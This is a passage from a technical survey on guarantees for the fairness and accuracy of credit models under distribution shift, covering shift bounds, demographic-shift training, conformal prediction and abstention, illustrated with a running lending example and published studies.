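A lender that wants to limit the gap between two groups' approval rates in advance has to assume something about how much its applicants will change. Researchers usually state this assumption as a maximum distance $B$ between the source distribution $S$ and the target distribution $T$, then look for the largest unfairness $\Delta(T)$ of any $T$ within that distance. Chen and colleagues set a separate limit for each group because an event such as a plant closure may affect one group much more than another. The largest unfairness is often hard to calculate exactly, so they derive simpler formulas for upper bounds on it.

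### Distances between populations

The guarantee depends on how one measures distance. Suppose half of a lender's past applicants earned \$30,000 and the other half \$40,000. The table shows three possible changes and the size of each on three common measures, calculated from the applicants' files alone.

| Change | Variance of the density ratio | Hellinger distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
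| 60% now earn \$30,000 and 40% earn \$40,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 | \$1,000 |
| Everyone earns \$1,000 less | Infinite | 1 | \$1,000 |
| Incomes stay the same, but nobody repays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The density ratio of a file is its frequency among new applicants divided by its frequency among old ones. In the first row, the ratio is 1.2 for the lower income and 0.8 for the higher. The ratio's average over the old applicants is always 1, and its variance measures how much the mix of applicants has changed. In the second row, the new incomes never occurred before, so their ratio is infinite.

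The Hellinger distance $H$ also compares frequencies:

$$H(S,T)^2 = 1 - \sum_x \sqrt{S(x)\,T(x)}.$$

It is 0 if the two populations are identical and 1 if they have no files in common. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change to people's files that would turn one population into the other. In the first row, 10% of people's files have to change by \$10,000, which is an average of \$1,000 across the population. Only the Wasserstein distance treats a slight change to everybody as a small shift.

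None of the three measures shows that people have stopped repaying. The lender can calculate them for files and outcomes together, which makes the last row a large shift, but this requires repayment data from the new population.

### When repayment rates change

Under label shift, the lender can derive a bound in a few lines. Let $p$ again be the share of a group that would repay, $t$ the approval rate among repayers and $f$ the approval rate among non-repayers. The group's overall approval rate is $f + p(t-f)$. Label shift changes $p$ but leaves $t$ and $f$ alone, so every change of 1 percentage point in repayment changes approvals by $t - f = 0.6$ points. If the repayment rates in the two groups change by at most $B_A$ and $B_B$, then

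$$\Delta(T) \le \Delta(S) + B_A\,|t_A - f_A| + B_B\,|t_B - f_B|.$$

This is Chen and colleagues' bound for two groups. (Their definition of the gap counts each pair of groups twice, but their proofs count it once, as here.) If each repayment rate changes by at most 5 points, the lender's gap is at most

$$0.10 + 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.16.$$

The gap reaches 16 points if repayment rises from 50% to 55% in group A and falls from 33% to 28% in group B, because the model then approves 53% of A and 37% of B. If repayment falls by 5 points in both groups, the gap stays at 10, but the formula still gives 16 because it does not depend on the direction of the changes. A lender that has good reason to expect no rise in either group can use a lower limit of 13 points. The closure of the large employer in B lowered repayment there by 13 points, which is outside the assumed range, so the 18-point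 gap that followed does not contradict the bound.

The formula gives a tighter guarantee for a less accurate model. The same shift could add 10 points to the gap instead of 6 if the model were perfect ($t = 1$ and $f = 0$), and would add nothing if the model approved good and bad risks equally often. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and guarantees that fairness will carry over. But an accurate model's approvals follow repayment, so some of the additional gap reflects a real difference in who repays. A lender that measures fairness by equalised odds doesn't face this trade-off, because label shift leaves that measure unchanged.

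### When the mix of applicants changes

Under covariate shift, the bound uses the density ratio $\omega(x)$ within each group. Let $a(x)$ be the model's probability of approving file $x$. One can calculate the new approval rate as the average of $\omega(x)\,a(x)$ over the old applicants. Since $\omega$ averages 1, the change in the approval rate is the covariance of $\omega$ and $a$. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $a$ is at most $\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}$, where $\beta$ is the group's old approval rate. If the variance of the density ratio in group $g$ is at most $V_g$, it follows that

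$$\Delta(T) \le \Delta(S) + \sqrt{\beta_A(1-\beta_A)V_A} + \sqrt{\beta_B(1-\beta_B)V_B}.$$

With $V = 0.04$ in each group, the lender's gap is at most

$$0.10 + \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.04} + \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.04} \approx 0.30.$$

A gap of 30 points requires a specific shift. In group A, the files the model approves must become 20% more common and the others 20% less common, which raises the approval rate to 60%. In group B, the files it approves must become about 24% less common, which lowers the approval rate to 30%. Most changes in a population do not follow a model's decisions so closely. Suppose the self-employed share of group B doubles from 10% to 20%, and the model approves 31% of self-employed applicants and 41% of the others. The approval rate falls by only 1 point, from 40% to 39%, but the variance of the density ratio is 0.11, for which the formula allows a fall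 of up to 16 points.

Applicants who respond to the model are an exception, because their changes follow its decisions. Chen and colleagues study a case in which people just below the cut-off try to raise their scores, and those closest to it succeed most often. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, the cut-off is 0.5, and only people in A know how to raise scores up to 0.1 below the cut-off. Then 5% of A moves above the cut-off, and the gap between the groups grows by 5 points. The general formula gives an upper limit of 13 points. Their simplified formula for this case leaves out the square root and gives 1.7 points, which is too low.

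Chen and colleagues present the general formula as a result about covariate shift, but their proof doesn't use that assumption. Approval rates depend only on the files and the model, so the formula also holds if people with the same file start to repay at a different rate, as they did when rents rose. The bound for equal opportunity does require the assumption, because that measure concerns people who would repay. To derive it, Chen and colleagues work out how far the approval rate among repayers can move in each group and take the worst combination. If that rate can be anywhere from 75% to 85% in group A and from 70% to 90% in group B, the gap can reach 15 points.

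### A test on census records

Chen and colleagues tested whether the bounds are useful for real shifts, using 1.6 million records from the US Census Bureau. Their models used ten features to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000, with separate cut-offs for women and men. They trained models on one state and applied them to other states in the same year, or to the same state four years later. A statistical test suggested that the differences between states were closer to covariate shift and the changes over time closer to label shift, although neither description fitted exactly.

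For shifts over time, the label-shift bound was higher than the actual growth of the gap between women and men, as a valid bound should be, and of the same order of magnitude. For shifts between states, the bound on the gap in positive predictions was informative only for some cut-offs. The bound for equal opportunity also stayed above the actual figures and came closest to them for accurate models.

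These results support the mathematics even where its assumptions are only roughly true. But the researchers had data from both populations and could calculate the size of each shift. A lender that issued a certificate in 2014 would have had to guess how much its applicants would change by 2018.

### Bounds on the error rate

The same approach works for accuracy. Let $e_S$ and $e_T$ be a model's error rates in the source and the target, and let $H$ be the Hellinger distance between the two populations, this time for files and outcomes together. Then

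$$\sqrt{e_S\,e_T} + \sqrt{(1-e_S)(1-e_T)} \ge 1 - H^2.$$

This is because sorting all cases into "right" and "wrong" cannot increase the distance between two populations. If the source error is 10% and $H$ is at most 0.1, the target error is at most about 20%. The error would double if, for example, the model got every self-employed applicant wrong and everyone else right, and the share of self-employed applicants rose from 10% to 20%.

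This bound holds for any kind of shift, including one that brings new kinds of applicants, and requires no access to the model's internals, although it weakens quickly as the shift grows. If a fifth of the applicants are of a new kind, $H$ is at least 0.32, and the limit on the error rate is 50% or more. But if the model was wrong about every new applicant and did as well as before on everyone else, its error rate would be only 28%.

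Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose a bound that would be easier to use:

$$R_T \le R_S + \rho L.$$

Here $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the model's average losses in the source and the target, and $\rho$ is the Wasserstein distance between the old and the new files. $L$ limits how much the loss can change per unit of change in the file when the outcome stays the same, and a verifier can calculate it from the model. The preprint's claim that the bound holds under covariate shift is incorrect.

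As a counterexample, suppose half of the past applicants had low incomes and all defaulted, while the other half had high incomes and all repaid. A model that predicts default for everyone is wrong about half of them. If all the new applicants have high incomes, it is wrong about all of them. People with the same income still repay at the same rate, so this is covariate shift. $L$ is zero because the model makes the same prediction for every applicant, so the bound limits the new error to 50%, but the actual error is 100%.

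The proof does not account for how the chance of repayment changes with income. Let $K$ be the most that this chance can change per unit of change in the file. For losses between 0 and 1, replacing $\rho L$ with $\rho(L + K)$ gives a correct bound. If the two incomes in the example are 1 unit apart, then $\rho = 0.5$ and $K = 1$, and the corrected limit is 100%. But $K$ describes the applicants, not the model, so no verifier can calculate it. The lender has to estimate it from past loans and assume that the estimate also holds where it has no loan data.

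### Populations in which both groups repay equally often

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, also use the Hellinger distance, but they consider only target populations in which every group has the same base rate. They look for the one within a given distance of the source in which the model has the highest average loss.

Finding the worst case starts with dividing people into subpopulations by group and outcome. The lender has four subpopulations, the repayers and non-repayers in group A and those in group B. If a shift changes only their proportions, the only facts needed about each subpopulation are its original share and the model's average loss on it. A standard optimisation program can then find the exact worst case. The lender's model is wrong about 20% of people in each of the four subpopulations, so its error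 rate is 20% in any mixture of them. If it were wrong about 40% of repayers in B, the worst population would contain as many of those repayers as the distance limit allows.

Kang and colleagues also handle shifts that change the people within each subpopulation. This calculation requires the variance of the loss as well, and its upper limit may be higher than the true worst case. Neither calculation takes longer for a larger model, because both use only summary figures about its losses.

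The restriction to equal base rates ensures that demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold, so any unfairness comes from the model and not from a conflict between definitions. Kang and colleagues prove that if the model errs on at most a share $\epsilon$ of every subpopulation in a target distribution that meets this restriction, its gaps in approval rates and in error rates are both at most $\epsilon$. A low average error would not be enough, because an average of 5% is compatible with a 50% error rate in a subpopulation that makes up a tenth of the total.

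But the restriction also excludes most of the shifts that a lender worries about. In the lending example, the two groups repay at 50% and 33%, and at 50% and 20% after the employer closes. The certificate covers neither population, because the groups' repayment rates differ in both. The nearest population with equal repayment rates is at a Hellinger distance of about 0.06, so with any smaller limit the certificate covers no population at all. The method is therefore more useful as a stress test of a model than as a guarantee about next year's applicants.

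Kang and colleagues compared their limits with the model's performance on 30,000 randomly generated target populations, using six datasets that included records of income, reoffending and law school results. The limit was usually close to the worst result they found when only the proportions of the subpopulations changed. It was looser when the people within the subpopulations also changed.

### Similar treatment across a range of populations

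All the fairness measures so far compare groups. Wicker, Piratia and Weller, in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, ask whether similar people will get similar predictions after a shift. For each applicant, they take the largest difference between the model's output for that person and its output for anyone sufficiently similar. They average this difference over the population and put an upper bound on the average for every population within some Wasserstein distance of the past applicants.

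For each applicant, Wicker and colleagues draw a box that contains everyone similar to that person, and use interval arithmetic to bound the network's outputs within the box. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. A shift may move each past applicant's file, as long as the average movement stays within a set limit. Anyone similar to the applicant after the move must lie within a larger box around the original file. The method enlarges the boxes accordingly and looks for the way to divide the movement among applicants that makes the average output range as large as possible.

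Earlier researchers tried to prove individual fairness for every possible input, which was practical only for networks with a few dozen hidden units. Training a network with 32 hidden units to meet that standard could take 12 hours on several graphics processors. Wicker and colleagues report that their method can train and certify networks about 100 times as large, and that its guarantees cover shifts of a realistic size.

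The guarantee limits only the average difference in scores between similar applicants, so it is a weak form of individual fairness for some of them. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the average difference is at most 0.02, one applicant in 50 could still get the opposite score from a nearly identical applicant.

### Training for a known kind of shift

The bounds above apply to a finished model. In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed building the guarantee into the training procedure instead. The user defines a measure $g$ that is positive when a model is unfair, and a tolerated risk $\delta$, such as 5%. The procedure would then return an unfair model for at most about 5% of random datasets drawn from the population. It may also return "no solution found", so users have to check how often it returns a usable model.

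Shifty, the method that Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, developed from this framework, extends the guarantee to a change in the population. It assumes that only the shares of certain categories of people change, such as the sexes or races, while the people within each category remain the same in all relevant respects. The procedure has three steps:

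- It splits the data in two and uses one half to choose a promising model.
- On the other half, it estimates how unfair that model will be after the shift. For this, it gives more weight to people whose category will become more common.
- It calculates an upper confidence limit for the unfairness and returns the model only if that limit is acceptable.

If Shifty chose and tested a model on the same data, it might pick one that looked fair in those data only by chance. Users who don't know the new shares can enter a range for each, and Shifty tests the worst combination.

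Specifying which categories will change can make a guarantee much tighter. Suppose the lender assumes that the self-employed share of group B, now 10%, will be between 5% and 40%, and that nothing else will change. The approval rate in B must then be between 37% and 40.5%. A share of 40% corresponds to a density ratio with a variance of 1. For that variance, the general formula would allow the approval rate to fall by 49 points, which is more than the current rate of 40%.

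Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on American census data and on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, where the models predicted university grades from entrance exams. In the tests where Shifty received the new shares, it never returned unfair models more than the permitted 5% of the time, while other methods often did. On the census data, its models were about as accurate as the best alternatives. On the Brazilian data, it often found no solution for three of the five fairness definitions. This was arguably the right answer, since every other method returned unfair models too often in those tests.

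The Brazilian test was demanding because one racial category grew from 0.6% to 30% of the population. Each record from that category therefore counted about 50 times as much as before, so a few hundred students had a large influence on the result. No method can get precise estimates from so few people, however it weights them.

The researchers created all these shifts by resampling their data, so the assumption about unchanged categories held exactly. They warn that the guarantee may fail if a real shift takes another form or falls outside the stated ranges. For example, reweighting by age and sex would not have been enough for the skin-condition model that was moved from the United States to Colombia, because the photographs also differed in other ways.

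### Choosing the size of the shift

The main objection to all these certificates is that nobody knows the size of a shift in advance, and the theorems give no basis for choosing $B$. A lender could choose a small $B$ to get an impressive guarantee, or a large one to be safe and get a guarantee that permits almost anything.

One reply is to report the largest shift at which the property still holds. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of 15 points. Under label shift, the lender needs $0.10 + 1.2B \le 0.15$, so the repayment rate in each group may change by up to 4.2 points. The regulator can compare this limit with past changes. In the Fannie Mae data, mortgages from 2010, when banks had become more selective, had a default rate 2.3 points lower than mortgages from 2006, which is within the limit. LendingClub's loans from 2016 had a default rate 7.7 points higher than its loans from 2013, which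 exceeds the limit. These changes are for all borrowers together, and the rate for a single group may change more.

Sampling error reduces the tolerance further. The lender's 10-point gap was estimated from 1,900 applicants, and its 95% interval reaches 14.5 points. Starting from 14.5, the repayment rates may change by only 0.4 points before the guarantee exceeds 15. With ten times as many applicants and the same observed gap, the interval would reach about 11.4 points, and the tolerance would be 3 points. A lender that wants a guarantee against shift therefore has a reason to collect more source data, even though those data contain no information about the shift.

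Reporting the largest tolerable shift is an improvement, since the lender can no longer hide an arbitrary choice of $B$. But it is most useful when people can judge whether a shift of that size is likely. An economist can give an informed opinion on whether repayment in a group might fall by 4 points. For a change in the mix of applicants, the corresponding limit is a density ratio variance of 0.0026, and hardly anyone has a view on whether the variance will stay below that. A rise in the self-employed share from 10% to 11.5% in both groups would reach it.

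Past changes are also a limited guide. A lender that looked only at earlier, quieter years would have underestimated the defaults on mortgages from 2007.

Another reply is to estimate the size of the shift from the files of new applicants, before anyone knows who repays. Gokavarapu and colleagues show how to do this for a single feature, such as income. The lender sorts each group's incomes, old and new, and pairs them in order. If three old applicants earned \$30,000, \$40,000 and \$50,000 and three new ones earn \$28,000, \$37,000 and \$52,000, the differences are \$2,000, \$3,000 and \$2,000. The average difference, about \$2,300, is the Wasserstein distance between the two samples. A certificate about the whole population would also need an allowance for sampling error.

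For demographic parity, however, a lender with the new files no longer needs a bound, because it can run the model on them and count the approvals in each group. The estimate is more useful for error rates and equal opportunity, which cannot be calculated from the files alone, but for those measures it relies on an assumption about outcomes.

Under label shift, the lender can calculate the repayment rate $p$ from the approval rate, $f + p(t - f)$, before any loans mature. After the employer closes, the model approves 32% of group B, which correctly gives $p = (0.32 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.2$. When rents rise instead, the approval rate stays at 40%, so the same calculation gives an unchanged repayment rate of 33%, although the true rate has fallen to 27%.

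The lender gets new files only after people have applied, so both ways of using them check a system already in use. They therefore also give up part of the original aim, which was to have a guarantee beforehand.

### Mixed shifts

A bound for one kind of shift can fail when several things change at once, because its measure of distance may not capture all of them. The label-shift bound, for instance, measures only changes in repayment rates. Suppose these rates stay the same in both groups, but a credit bureau stops recording certain payments that are common in group B. The model now approves 60% of repayers in B instead of 80%, and 10% of non-repayers instead of 20%. The overall approval rate in B falls from 40% to 27%, so the gap between the groups grows from 10 to 23 points. The measured label shift is zero, so the bound would still be 10 points.

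Chen and colleagues explain that adding a bound for the change in the mix of applicants to a bound for the change in repayment requires information about the population between the two steps. Suppose the mix in group B changes first, and repayers and non-repayers in the new mix are easier to tell apart, so that $t - f$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If repayment then falls by 5 points, approvals fall by 4 points, whereas a calculation from the source would give 3. Because both changes actually happen at the same time, there is no intermediate population from which to collect data.

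A lender can avoid the problem by using a bound that doesn't depend on the kind of shift. The formula with the density ratio covers approval rates under any change in the files, and the Hellinger bound covers error rates under any change in files and outcomes. But these bounds allow for many shifts that will never happen, so they are much looser. A lender that expects the self-employed share of B to double can guarantee either that approvals in B will fall by 1 point if nothing else changes, or that they will fall by at most 16 points under any shift of the same measured size.

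## Uncertainty estimates and declining to decide

A bound that depends on the size of a shift requires a guess about the whole population of future applicants. A lender can also consider applicants one at a time, letting the model make the decisions it is likely to get right and passing the others to a loan officer. This approach, called abstention, helps only if the lender can tell which decisions are doubtful and the loan officer decides those cases better than the model would.

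### Noise and lack of data

Two applicants can have the same predicted risk of default, say 30%, for different reasons. The lender has records of 5,000 people like the first applicant, and 1,500 of them defaulted. More records would hardly change the estimate, because nothing in the files shows who will fall ill or lose a job. The lender has never had a borrower like the second applicant, so for her 30% is little more than a guess. Uncertainty that comes from noise in the world is aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of data is epistemic. (Neither includes moral uncertainty about what the lender owes its applicants.)

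A single probability does not separate the two. An ensemble tries to, by training several networks on the same data from different random starting values. The networks usually agree where they had plenty of data and may disagree elsewhere. Suppose five networks give the first applicant default risks of 28%, 29%, 30%, 31% and 32%, and the second 5%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 55%. Both averages are 30%. With $p_i$ for the risk from network $i$, $\bar p$ for the average and $M$ for the number of networks,

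$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the total variance of the outcome, 0.21 for both applicants. The last term measures disagreement between the networks. It accounts for 0.1% of the total for the first applicant and 16% for the second.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that 10% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% default. Suppose the lender's model gives 600 borrowers a risk of 10% and another 400 a risk of 40%. If 60 and 160 of them default, the model is perfectly calibrated. Now a recession comes and 90 and 220 default instead, which is 15% and 55%. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between predicted and actual frequency, weighted by the number of people:

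$$0.6 \times |0.10 - 0.15| + 0.4 \times |0.40 - 0.55| = 0.09.$$

A low calibration error does not make a model useful. A model that gave all 1,000 borrowers a risk of 22% would also have been perfectly calibrated before the recession. A low calibration error can hide differences between groups. If half of the 600 low-risk borrowers belong to group A and default at 5%, and the other half belong to group B and default at 15%, the average default rate is still 10%.

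Developers often correct calibration after training with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant $T$. With $T = 2$, a probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). The developer chooses the $T$ that best fits a set of held-out source cases. Since $T$ is a single number fitted to old data, there is no reason it should still fit after a shift.

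In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made an early large comparison of such methods. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five intensities, to the photographs the networks had to classify. Temperature scaling worked well on the original photographs, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortions grew. Ensembles did best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did not do better than a smaller one, so the extra size of an ensemble does not explain its advantage.

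Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports one case in which a satellite-image model's calibration error under heavy cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner. Ensembles of foundation models, large networks that developers first train on broad data and then adapt to a task, were the best calibrated. Adding unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, improved the calibration of single models on shifted data. But it often made calibration worse on the original population, and for ensembles it often made calibration worse on the shifted one too. A developer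 who wants good probabilities both before and after a shift may therefore have to compromise, without knowing how large the shift will be.

### Confidence about unfamiliar people

One might expect a model's probabilities to move towards 50% for people unlike any in its data. Often the opposite happens. Suppose all past borrowers earned between \$20,000 and \$80,000, and the lender fitted

$$P(\text{repays}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.05(x - 40)}},$$

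where $x$ is income in thousands of dollars. Someone who earns \$80,000 gets a probability of 88%. Someone who earns \$200,000 gets 99.97%, although the lender has never had such a borrower. The formula simply continues the trend.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) explain in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that neural networks with ReLU units also extend straight lines beyond their data. Models built from decision trees instead treat everyone above the highest income threshold alike, with the same stated uncertainty. An ensemble signals an unfamiliar case only if its members extrapolate differently. Five networks with the same design and the same data may all continue the same trend and agree on a wrong answer. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on images that were not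 digits. Most methods still assigned these images to a digit with high confidence.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that fits a curve to data, with a band of uncertainty around it. The band usually gets wider farther from the data, at a rate that depends on settings the developer chose or fitted to the old data.

OOD scores directly estimate how unfamiliar each input is. The usual baseline uses the probability of the model's top answer and treats a low probability as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. This baseline has the problem described above, because it rates the \$200,000 applicant as the most familiar case of all. It also flags familiar people whose outcomes are hard to predict. Other scores use the distance to the nearest training cases, but the results on learnability imply that no score works for every kind of unfamiliar input.

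*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes the AUROC, the usual measure of how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. A score with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. For example, a score with an AUROC of 0.96 might flag 90% of unfamiliar applicants and 10% of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 applicants are unfamiliar, it flags 90 of them and 990 familiar ones, so only about 8% of those flagged are unfamiliar.

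### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a guaranteed error rate from any model, however poor. It returns a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one, and the guarantee covers how often the set contains the true outcome. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, the lender would proceed as follows:

- It sets aside 99 old loans that it did not use to fit the model.
- It gives each loan a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. If the model predicted repayment with 80% probability, the score is 0.2 for a borrower who repaid and 0.8 for one who defaulted.
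- It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold, say 0.7.
- For a new applicant, it keeps every outcome whose score would be at most 0.7, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 30%.

An applicant with an 85% probability of repaying gets the set "repays". One with a 60% probability gets the set "repays or defaults", which is a natural signal to abstain.

The proof assumes only that the new applicant and the 99 old borrowers are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have come in any order. Ignoring ties, the new applicant's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set misses the true outcome only if the rank is above 90, which has a probability of 10%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the set then contains both outcomes more often.

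A set that contains both outcomes cannot be wrong, so all the errors occur among the other applicants. If half of all applicants get both outcomes, the model may be wrong about 20% of those it decides. Also, the 99 old loans all went to people the lender had approved. People it would normally refuse are not exchangeable with them, even if the population has not changed.

### Weights for a new mix of applicants

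Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that one can correct for covariate shift by weighting each old case by its density ratio, as Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*.

Suppose the self-employed share of applicants rises from 10% to 50%. Each self-employed borrower then has a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and each salaried one a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. If the 99 old loans went to 90 salaried and 9 self-employed borrowers, their total weight is $50 + 45 = 95$. A new self-employed applicant adds 5, bringing the total to 100. The lender sets the lowest threshold at which old loans with scores up to that threshold have at least 90 of this 100. Self-employed borrowers now account for almost half the weight of the old loans instead of about a tenth. If the model predicts less accurately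 for them than for salaried ones, the threshold rises, and more applicants get both outcomes.

The new applicant's own weight counts towards the total, but her score is unknown. If she belongs to a kind of worker that made up 0.1% of old applicants and makes up 5% of new ones, her weight is 50. If none of the 99 old borrowers was of this kind, their total weight is about 94, so she has about 35% of the total. The old borrowers have only the other 65%, so no threshold can reach 90%. The method therefore returns both outcomes, which amounts to abstaining because the old loans contain too little information about people like her.

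The guarantee requires that the density ratio is known and that people with the same file still repay at the same rate. The lender can estimate the ratio by training a program to distinguish old files from new ones, but can't check the second condition without new outcomes. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) lists variants for other cases, including one for label shift. Gibbs and Candès mention a method by Cauchois and colleagues that chooses a threshold cautious enough for every target distribution within a stated distance. The lender again has to guess that distance in advance.

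### A test beyond the range of the data

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. In a typical case, they trained a model on a power plant's output during the coolest 75% of hours and tested it on the hottest 25%. The other hard shifts included concrete older than any in the training data, a new kind of engine fault and an air-quality sensor in its first winter. The researchers tuned every method on source data only, because the developers of a real system could not have looked at the new outcomes.

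| | Cases from the source distribution | Cases after a hard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal methods | At least 94.6% covered on every dataset | See the rows below |
| The 11 methods that always return an interval | – | 40% to 75% covered on average, depending on the method |
| Weighted conformal method | – | Abstains on 85% of cases on average |

The 11 methods missed the true value five to twelve times as often as they should have. The researchers found no systematic difference in rank between the methods after a hard shift, although seven datasets are too few to rule one out. Careful tuning did not help either, since the methods that improved most on held-out source data did not improve more after the hard shift (the correlation was 0.04). Some Gaussian process intervals covered every true value, but only because they were twice as wide as the full range of the data.

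Where the new inputs lay outside the range of the old ones, the weighted method abstained on 98% of cases, as it should. Its few answers were not always reliable. For concrete, its intervals covered only 67% of the cases it answered. The method abstained just as often when the researchers gave it the exact weights, so better weights would not have reduced abstentions. The engine fault and the winter sensor were more worrying. The sensor readings looked like earlier ones but had a different relation to the outcome, and in such cases the method answers instead of abstaining. The lender's rents, which no form records, pose the same problem.

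These are predictions of physical quantities, not decisions about people, and the researchers chose severe shifts. But the failures result from how the methods extrapolate, so there is little reason to expect credit models to avoid them.

### Correcting the error rate from feedback

Gibbs and Candès dropped the assumption about the shift altogether. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the permitted miss rate after every case. Let $\alpha$ be the target, such as 10%, and $\alpha_t$ the rate used for case $t$. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise. Then

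$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the next set more cautious, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss for every nine hits leaves $\alpha_t$ unchanged.

For any sequence of data whatsoever, the average miss rate over $T$ cases satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

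If $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.1$ and the lender makes 10,000 decisions, the right side is $0.905/50 \approx 0.018$. The miss rate is therefore between 8.2% and 11.8%, even if a recession starts halfway through or someone chooses the applicants to defeat the method.

The proof first shows that $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1 + \gamma$. When $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method returns every possible outcome, so it cannot miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. When $\alpha_t$ goes above 1, the method returns no outcome, so it must miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. The total change in $\alpha_t$ over $T$ cases is $\gamma$ times the difference between the permitted and actual number of misses, so that difference is limited too. By the same reasoning, there can be at most 302 misses in any 1,000 consecutive cases, which is a better limit for a bad period than long-run guarantees generally give,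 but still three times the target.

A larger step gives a tighter bound. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the miss rate over 10,000 cases would be within 0.2 percentage points of the target. But three misses in a row could then make the method return every outcome for the next applicant, whatever is in her file.

In tests, the method performed well on the volatility of 12 stocks. The version without adjustment clearly failed on some of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The method also worked on county results from the 2020 American presidential election, ordered by time zone, where the version without adjustment missed too often whenever the count reached a new zone.

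In both tests, the true value became known after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès describe delayed outcomes as an open problem. This is a serious obstacle for a mortgage lender, which learns some outcomes late and others never. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because a procedure can meet it without predicting anything. For example, a procedure that returns every possible outcome for nine of every ten applicants and none for the tenth misses exactly 10% of the time.

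### Coverage for one person or one group

None of these methods guarantees a 90% chance of a correct set for the roofer in particular. Conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage on average over applicants, so coverage can be much lower in a small group. The adaptive method guarantees coverage only over the long run, so all the misses could fall on group B.

Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues studied the limits of such conditional guarantees in 2020. Lawal and colleagues state the main consequence, that no method can guarantee from a finite sample that it will achieve coverage for every possible input. If hardly any two applicants have identical files, the records contain no repeated outcomes for people like the roofer, and without further assumptions they are consistent with almost any prediction about him. A method that always returned both outcomes would include the correct one for everyone,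 but it wouldn't help anyone decide.

The lender can guarantee coverage for a group if it names the group in advance. For group B, it can run the procedure using only old loans from B. A miss rate of 10% requires at least nine such loans, and many more for a useful threshold. But the number of groups grows quickly. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic categories and ten regions make 600 combinations, and some will have no old loans at all. Nobody can guarantee coverage for any group a critic picks afterwards, because the critic could pick the people whose sets were wrong. In tests by Lawal and colleagues, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average even under a moderate shift.

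### Which cases the model declines

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, examined how accuracy changes for different groups when a model declines the cases it is least confident about. Average accuracy improved on all five of the image and text datasets they used, in which models tend to rely on shortcuts, but accuracy for the worst-performing group often rose little or fell.

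In one dataset, the model had to judge how the meanings of two sentences were related, and it relied too much on negation words. When it decided only the half of all cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. In a second dataset, where the model had to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model declined more cases.

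The cause is that shortcuts produce confident mistakes. In a set of chest X-rays, most patients with fluid around the lungs also had a chest tube or similar device. A model that has learned to look for the device will confidently clear a patient who has fluid but no device, and that patient may be the one whom nobody has treated yet. A lender could have the same problem:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
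| Applicants | 900 | 100 |
| Right decisions if the model decides everyone | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| Unsure cases passed to an officer | 270 | 40 |
| Right decisions among the rest | 610 of 630 (97%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

With abstention, overall accuracy rises from 87% to 93%, but the officer never sees most of the model's mistakes in B because the model made those predictions with high confidence.

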